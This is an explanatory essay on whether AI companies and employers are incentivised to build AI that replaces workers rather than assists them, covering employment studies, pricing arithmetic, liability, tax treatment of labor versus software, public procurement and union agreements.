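So far, the effects on employment appear mainly among young people, and studies disagree even about those. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. This is the expected result if employers mostly react to AI by hiring less, as the companies in Anthropic's interviews did.

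Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain at least part of that decline. In its own labor market study, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers and only suggestive evidence of slower hiring of young workers.

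Firms that buy AI may add workers. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites a finding that employment rose 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI products for businesses, driven by the firms that spent the most on them per employee. But firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI. SIEPR also reports doubts about companies that blame layoffs on AI, since some may be cutting jobs to free up cash for AI investments or to undo overhiring from the pandemic.

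These studies compare occupations by how exposed they are to AI, or firms by whether they adopted it, so none of their results can show how a particular design choice affects jobs. A programmer who accepts suggestions one line at a time and a programmer who supervises ten agents count as equally exposed. Anthropic's measure of exposure gives automated uses more weight than augmenting ones, but still produces one score for a whole occupation.

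An employer with many offices could run a better test by randomly giving half of them an AI assistant that drafts replies for workers to send and the other half a version that sends replies itself, then tracking hiring, pay and unaided skill for two years. The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond came fairly close, but all the workers got the same assistant, so it could measure the effect of having the tool but not the effect of changing its design.

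## Do AI companies have an incentive to prefer full automation?

Employers can only choose among the tools on sale. AI companies have a financial incentive to build systems that do whole jobs, because employers spend far more on wages than on software. How strong that incentive is depends on what the companies can charge, how often their systems work and who pays for mistakes. The companies' stated goals are a separate matter, and have changed over the past year.

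### What the companies say

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Acemoglu and colleagues point out that AGI is central to the charters of OpenAI and several of its competitors. The definition makes autonomy part of the goal, but it doesn't determine what a company would sell after building AGI, because a system that can do a job alone can also advise the person who does it.

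In the fall of 2025, OpenAI said it wanted to build an AI system that could do research entirely on its own by March 2028. By June 2026 it had softened this goal. In *Built for broad benefit*, a new plan for the company, CEO Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, quoted in The Decoder). They now expected AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, working with its human researchers. The Decoder leaves open whether the reasons for the change were technical or social.

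Altman wrote in May that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". iProfesional's *Sam Altman rechazó comparar la IA con la Revolución Industrial* (2026) reports that he argued again in September for AI that extends human abilities rather than only automating tasks. In a policy paper on what it calls the participation economy, OpenAI urges governments and companies to encourage AI that brings workers better work and higher incomes.

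Tadepalli thinks AI companies talk this way because it sounds better than admitting that they plan to automate almost all work. Nobody can check this guess about motives from the statements alone. But the statements constrain OpenAI very little, since none of them rules out a product.

Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025, openly aims to automate all work. It builds simulated work environments and tests that AI developers can use to train agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports that another start-up raised money in October from backers including Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, for simulated jobs in which agents can practice.

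Two other companies started with the opposite aim. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025 and said it would build systems that work with people, not only autonomous ones. Five founders, including former Anthropic and xAI researchers, launched humans& in January 2026. According to *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* (Johnivan, 2026), its founders want AI to fit into everyday activities such as messaging friends and colleagues.

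### Wages and software budgets

Mechanize's founders based their financial argument for automation on the total amount paid to workers, which they put at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. The research firm Gartner estimated that the world spent around $1.2 trillion on software in 2025. A company that helps workers usually competes for part of the software budget, while one that replaces them can set its price by comparison with their wages.

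A hypothetical example shows how much more an AI company could earn by replacing workers than by assisting them. Suppose it charges $30 a month for each worker who uses its assistant, as Microsoft did when it launched 365 Copilot for businesses in 2023. Each subscription earns $360 a year. If the company could instead replace a worker paid $50,000 a year and charge a fifth of the wage, it would earn $10,000 a year. Replacing 36 workers would then earn as much as selling 1,000 subscriptions, so replacement would earn more once it worked for over 3.6 percent of the jobs that would otherwise have subscriptions.

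The company can also sell both products. If replacement works for 36 of the jobs, it can still sell seats for the other 964 and earn about $707,000 instead of $360,000. The 3.6 percent figure matters more when the company decides which product its researchers should work on.

An AI company could plausibly charge a fifth of a worker's wage for doing the same work. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, priced its AI agent, Fin, at 99 cents per resolved query. If a support worker resolves 40 queries a day, 250 days a year, Intercom would earn $9,900 a year for having Fin resolve them instead.

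Per-outcome pricing also affects how a product team designs handoffs. Under Intercom's 2025 terms, the company could earn a fee if a customer left a conversation with Fin without asking for more help, but it earned nothing if Fin passed the query to a person. A company paid this way loses the fee each time its agent hands a query to a person, even when the handoff is the right decision.

Seat pricing has nearly the opposite effect. A software company that charges a call center $30 a month for each of 100 users earns $36,000 a year. If the company's own AI lets the call center cut its staff to 60, that revenue falls to $21,600. The company therefore has a reason to keep people at work, or to stop charging by the seat before its customers need fewer seats.

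Agents also use more computing power than chats. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and systems of several agents about 15 times as many. This gives a company a financial reason to sell autonomy only if the customer pays for the extra use, for example by the token. Under a flat monthly fee, the extra use raises the company's costs but not its revenue. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude Code subscribers in 2025 after some had run it around the clock.

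### Why replacement may earn less

The example assumes that the company can keep charging $10,000, but competitors could force that price down. In TasteVal, a test of AI research skill, Claude Opus 5.5's runs cost about 3.1 percent as much as an expert's. If competition pushed the price of replacing any worker down to that share of the wage, the company would receive only about $1,550 for the $50,000 job. This is a rough guide at best, because TasteVal involves designing AI experiments, which is an unusual job. Competition can also lower the price of seats, and if both prices fell by the same proportion, the 3.6 percent wouldn't change.

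Reliability matters even more, because it determines how many jobs the AI can take over. Acemoglu and two colleagues argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, but a collaboration tool doesn't. A stethoscope helps a doctor even though it misses things, because the doctor can still use judgment. The argument is good for surgery but weaker for work where mistakes are easy to fix. It also depends on how capable the AI is, and agents have improved a great deal since the economists made it in February.

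But agents still need help on long tasks. OpenAI found that a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully (Fortune, 2026). An employer that has to pay for this help will pay less for the agent. In the example, replacing the worker saves the employer $40,000 after the $10,000 fee. If supervising the agent takes a fifth of the time of another worker who earns $50,000, the saving falls to $30,000. The employer might then insist on paying only $5,000 for the agent, which would double the break-even share to 7.2 percent.

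Liability may make full automation less profitable for AI companies. When a person uses an assistant, the person usually makes the final decision and their employer is responsible for it. When an agent acts alone, the customer may want the AI company to cover its mistakes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada bore that cost itself, but after a ruling like this, a careful buyer will ask its supplier to share the risk. If an agent handles 10,000 queries a year at $1 each and one in 1,000 leads to a $500 claim, the claims come to $5,000, or half of the agent's revenue.

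Assistants can also cost much more than $30. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced individual plans at $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. The table shows how these changes affect the example, taking each one separately except in the last row.

| Situation | A seat earns | A replacement earns | Replacement earns more above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $360 | $10,000 | 3.6% of jobs |
| Employer pays half as much because of supervision | $360 | $5,000 | 7.2% |
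| AI company pays $5,000 in claims | $360 | $5,000 | 7.2% |
| Competition cuts the price to 3.1% of the wage | $360 | $1,550 | 23% |
| Seat costs $200 a month | $2,400 | $10,000 | 24% |
| $200 seat, and replacement at 3.1% of the wage | $2,400 | $1,550 | Never |

These amounts are revenue, not profit, and the table leaves out the cost of computing, which is probably higher for an agent that does the whole job.

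Replacement looks so attractive in the original example because the seat's price is low. An assistant that makes a $50,000 worker 20 percent more productive adds roughly $10,000 worth of work, and the employer pays $360 for the seat. If the AI company could charge a fifth of that benefit, as it does for a replacement, it would earn $2,000 from the seat and the break-even share would be 20 percent. Employers may pay less for augmentation partly because a saved salary shows up in the accounts, while a worker's extra output may not. An AI company could better justify a higher price if it proved its assistant's effect by testing people with and without it.

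### What buyers want

AI companies will build AI that replaces workers if employers ask for it, and employers sometimes have reasons to ask that have little to do with productivity. Acemoglu and colleagues write that a firm in conflict with a union may automate to depend less on the union's members. A firm may also automate because its workers earn more than they could elsewhere, and it wants to keep that extra pay, which economists call a rent, for itself. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo which found that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn rents.

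An invented example shows how this can make the economy poorer. A technician produces $100,000 of value a year and earns $70,000. In another job, the technician could produce $50,000 of value a year and earn the same amount. A machine that does the technician's current work costs $60,000.

| | Technician stays | Machine replaces technician |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Technician earns | $70,000 | $50,000 |
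| Total | $100,000 | $90,000 |

When the firm replaces the technician with a machine, it gains $10,000 and the technician loses $20,000. The machine costs $60,000 and frees up a person whose time is worth $50,000 elsewhere, but the firm comes out ahead because it no longer pays the technician's rent, the $20,000 of their wage above what they could earn elsewhere. A tool that made the technician harder to replace would have strengthened their position when asking for a raise, so the firm might not buy it even if it raised output.

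Not every buyer uses AI mainly to cut costs. In Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies, far more uses of AI increased output than cut costs. Growing companies may care more about increasing output than about reducing staff, although many of the same companies were also hiring less.

Some employers have tried replacing workers with AI and then partly reversed the change. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. The following year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again. But it kept the assistant, and later said it was doing the work of more than 850 agents.

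In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The workers' union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. The bank apologized and reversed the cuts, conceding that it hadn't properly considered everything relevant to whether it needed the jobs.

Both cases involved AI that is now old, so they are weak evidence that replacement would fail today. They are better evidence that automation is easy to sell even when it works badly, because the manager who buys it can announce the savings before anyone has measured the quality.

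Public opposition could make full automation harder to sell. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 52 percent of US workers were worried about how AI would affect their jobs. Among those who used AI at work, 42 percent expected it to reduce their future job opportunities, compared with 30 percent of those who didn't. Such worries give AI companies a reason to talk about augmentation, but give them a reason to build it only if workers can influence what their employers buy or voters can influence the law.

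Workers can also resist the alternative to full automation if a tool requires them to learn new skills and change their habits. The three economists accept that this may discourage firms from developing such tools.

### What researchers are trying to build

The goal of matching human beings is much older than the companies now pursuing it, so money doesn't fully explain it. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) traces the goal to Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a person. He also argues that technologists, business executives and policymakers all have stronger incentives to automate than is good for society.

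"The Turing Trap" argues that workers lose power when machines can replace them. They lose political influence and can no longer bargain for a share of what the machines produce, so they may be trapped in a situation that leaves them worse off. If the machines still require human labor, workers can insist on a share because they can refuse to work.

Brynjolfsson also argues that imitation is a limited ambition. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job that existed, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and tunics without working, but no antibiotics or aircraft. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from doing new things.

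This is a strong argument against copying existing jobs but a weaker one against autonomous AI in general, since an autonomous system might discover the antibiotic itself. People would then get the new product, but the argument about bargaining power would still apply because nobody would need their labor to make it.

Unger and Narayanan likewise attribute the preference for automation partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. They describe a widespread belief that AI has an internal logic that leads to automation regardless of what people want. The usual practice of testing AI on its own reinforces this culture.

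A belief that AGI will arrive soon can also discourage work on tools for people to use. If a machine will do the whole job in three years, a tool that takes two years to build and another year to learn looks like a waste of money. Acemoglu and colleagues think it is foolish to treat that future as certain, and would rather prepare for several possible futures. Their advice applies even if AGI might be close, because a company that gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving soon still has to make money if it doesn't.

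Leading companies that have learned to build and sell automation also tend to keep doing so. Start-ups often build on these companies' models, sell to them or hope to be bought by them. At a February 2026 event described in The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), the three economists expressed concern that established firms often buy promising start-ups. However, the economists have no authoritative measure of how much investment goes to each kind of AI and rely mostly on informal evidence.

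### Do the products match the statements?

Investors are willing to pay for autonomy. Dina (2026), in *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation*, reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was considering raising money at that valuation before the end of the year, up from $48 billion in September. By comparison, investors valued humans& at about $4.48 billion when they invested $480 million in January.

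The two valuations aren't a fair test of the two ideas, because Cognition had been selling Devin for well over a year, whereas humans& had no public product when it launched. Cognition also bought Windsurf, a code editor for people who work alongside AI, in 2025. If anything, the $480 million humans& raised shows that investors don't consider collaboration a hopeless business, but it doesn't show that employers will pay for it.

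Thinking Machines has gone further toward its stated aim with its interaction model, which people can interrupt while it talks. But its first product, released in October 2025, was Tinker, a service for customizing AI models. Customers can use Tinker to train a model to help a worker or to do the job alone. So a founding aim doesn't commit a company to one use of its technology, just as Altman's post doesn't commit OpenAI to one.

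OpenAI and Anthropic both sell seats for people and agents that can work alone, often in the same subscription, so their products are consistent with wanting either to augment people or to replace them. A better test would be whether they give anything up to avoid replacing people. If OpenAI turned down revenue from an agent because it replaced workers, or trained a model to leave its users more skilled even though it worked more slowly, its statements about augmenting people would deserve more weight. Its June plan to have AI work with its researchers doesn't meet this test if the agents still need human help, because OpenAI wouldn't be giving anything up.

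I think the evidence suggests that AI companies have an incentive to make their systems capable of full automation, and that this incentive grows as the systems become more reliable. They have much less reason to insist that customers automate fully. A company that charges by the token earns money whether a customer replaces its staff with AI or gives each employee ten agents, though in the second case it earns more if all ten agents keep running.

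### Taxing labor and software equally

Governments could change what employers find profitable. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the effective tax rate on US labor was between 25.5 and 33.5 percent. The rate on software and equipment was about 10 percent in the 2010s and fell to about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform, largely because firms could deduct the cost of their investments sooner.

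As a simplified example, if these tax rates are shares of what the employer pays, a worker who takes home $50,000 costs about $67,100 at a 25.5 percent rate, and a machine that costs $60,000 before tax costs about $63,200 at 5 percent. The employer buys the machine even though it costs $10,000 more than the worker before tax. If both were taxed at the same rate, the worker would be cheaper.

The three economists estimated that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best mix of taxes in their model would raise employment by about 4 percent and labor's share of income by 0.8 percentage points. That would be a large effect for a tax reform, but the model describes the economy before modern AI.

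Taxing workers and machines equally matters most when they cost nearly the same. If AI can do a $50,000 job for $10,000, a 25 percent tax on the fee raises it only to $12,500. In TasteVal, AI cost 3.1 percent as much as human work, so the tax would make almost no difference to the decision to automate. It would probably do more to stop automation that barely saves money, such as a checkout machine, than to protect anyone whose work AI does cheaply and well.

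An employer can generally deduct the monthly fee for an AI subscription right away, just as it deducts wages, so it doesn't need a faster write-off. The faster write-off benefits the AI company that buys the chips. Payroll taxes apply to wages but not to subscription fees, so changing them would affect an employer's choice between a worker and an AI agent more directly than changing how firms write off computers.

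### Buying AI on different terms

Public money already pays for much of the work that Acemoglu and colleagues most want AI to support. Government insurance programs covered 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023. Public funds cover 92 percent of school spending and 39 percent of higher education spending. Governments could set goals for the AI that hospitals and schools buy, or have public insurance pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with AI support.

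The US government has used money to spread a technology before. About 10 percent of hospitals had electronic health records when a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties to encourage them, and nearly all had them within a decade. But it is easier to check whether a hospital has installed software than whether the software has made a nurse's judgment more valuable.

As Tadepalli argues, nobody can certify in advance that a tool will be good for jobs and wages. But a contract can cover narrower things that the buyer can check. A school system could require the supplier to show that teachers and the AI do better together than either does alone. It could also make renewal depend on a test of what teachers can do without the tool six months later, and forbid the supplier from training a replacement on teachers' corrections. These terms wouldn't guarantee any teacher's job, but they would give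 the supplier a reason to improve results that an ordinary contract doesn't pay for.

Research funding has less influence. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues think is enough to make a difference. One investment round at humans& raised about a sixth of that annual amount. Industry also hired nearly 70 percent of new US AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004, so grants now reach a smaller part of the field. Grants would probably achieve the most in work that companies have little reason to fund, such as long trials of whether people keep their skills, or designs that any company could copy.

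The economists also suggest competitive prizes, so that officials don't have to pick the winning design in advance. Someone would still have to choose the winning criteria. A prize for how well nurses diagnose without AI after a year of using it would reward something quite different from a prize for the most accurate AI.

### What workers can bargain for

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won rules on AI in 2023 after a strike of almost five months. Under its agreement with the studios, which ran until May 2026, a studio couldn't require a writer to use AI and had to disclose any AI-generated material it gave the writer. Writers could choose to use AI if the studio agreed.

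The most useful part of the agreement was a rule on pay and credit that text written by AI didn't count as source material. Without that rule, a studio could have had AI produce a poor first draft, then hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate for a rewrite. The agreement therefore removed one of the main ways to save money by using AI. Unlike a ban, it left writers free to use AI when they found it helpful.

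The agreement didn't settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, and it covered only companies that had signed it. The writers also had unusual bargaining power because they could stop production across an industry. A freelancer who writes product descriptions has no union and can't halt production by striking. Acemoglu and colleagues would therefore also change the law to give workers more control over the use of their expertise as training data, so that protection doesn't depend on the ability to strike.

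### Leaving it to the market

Unger and Narayanan propose a bottom-up plan that relies on the market. They argue that trying to automate all human labor is unpromising both technically and economically, and that a small but growing number of businesses have come to agree after disappointing results. Developers could win these customers by solving the problems of collaboration, such as making an agent's work easy to inspect and its replies fast enough for conversation.

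This plan has the advantage that nobody needs to pass a law or decide which technologies count as "pro-worker". It could work well where a person still improves the result, because an employer would lose money by removing that person.

But the market won't protect workers who no longer contribute anything, and it can fail to protect those who are still useful. The firm in the earlier example made more money by replacing its technician, although the economy lost $10,000. Even with better collaborative AI, the firm would still want to keep the technician's extra pay. Disappointed buyers may also wait for a better agent. Klarna resumed hiring people but kept using AI to do their work.

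### Would these measures change the technology?

A measure that changes who gets the money can also change what companies find worth inventing. Tadepalli therefore draws too sharp a line by regarding taxes, competition law and bargaining rights as redistribution, not as a way to get better AI. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries with faster-aging workforces, which make middle-aged workers scarce, used and developed more industrial robots. If the supply of workers can influence which machines engineers build, taxes and labor agreements that change the cost of replacing workers probably can too.

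The effect would be slow, though, and one country's rules may do little to change a model sold worldwide. Products built on that model would show the effect sooner. If a studio can't save money by using an AI first draft, a software company has less reason to sell the studio a tool that writes one, and more reason to make a tool writers would choose to use.
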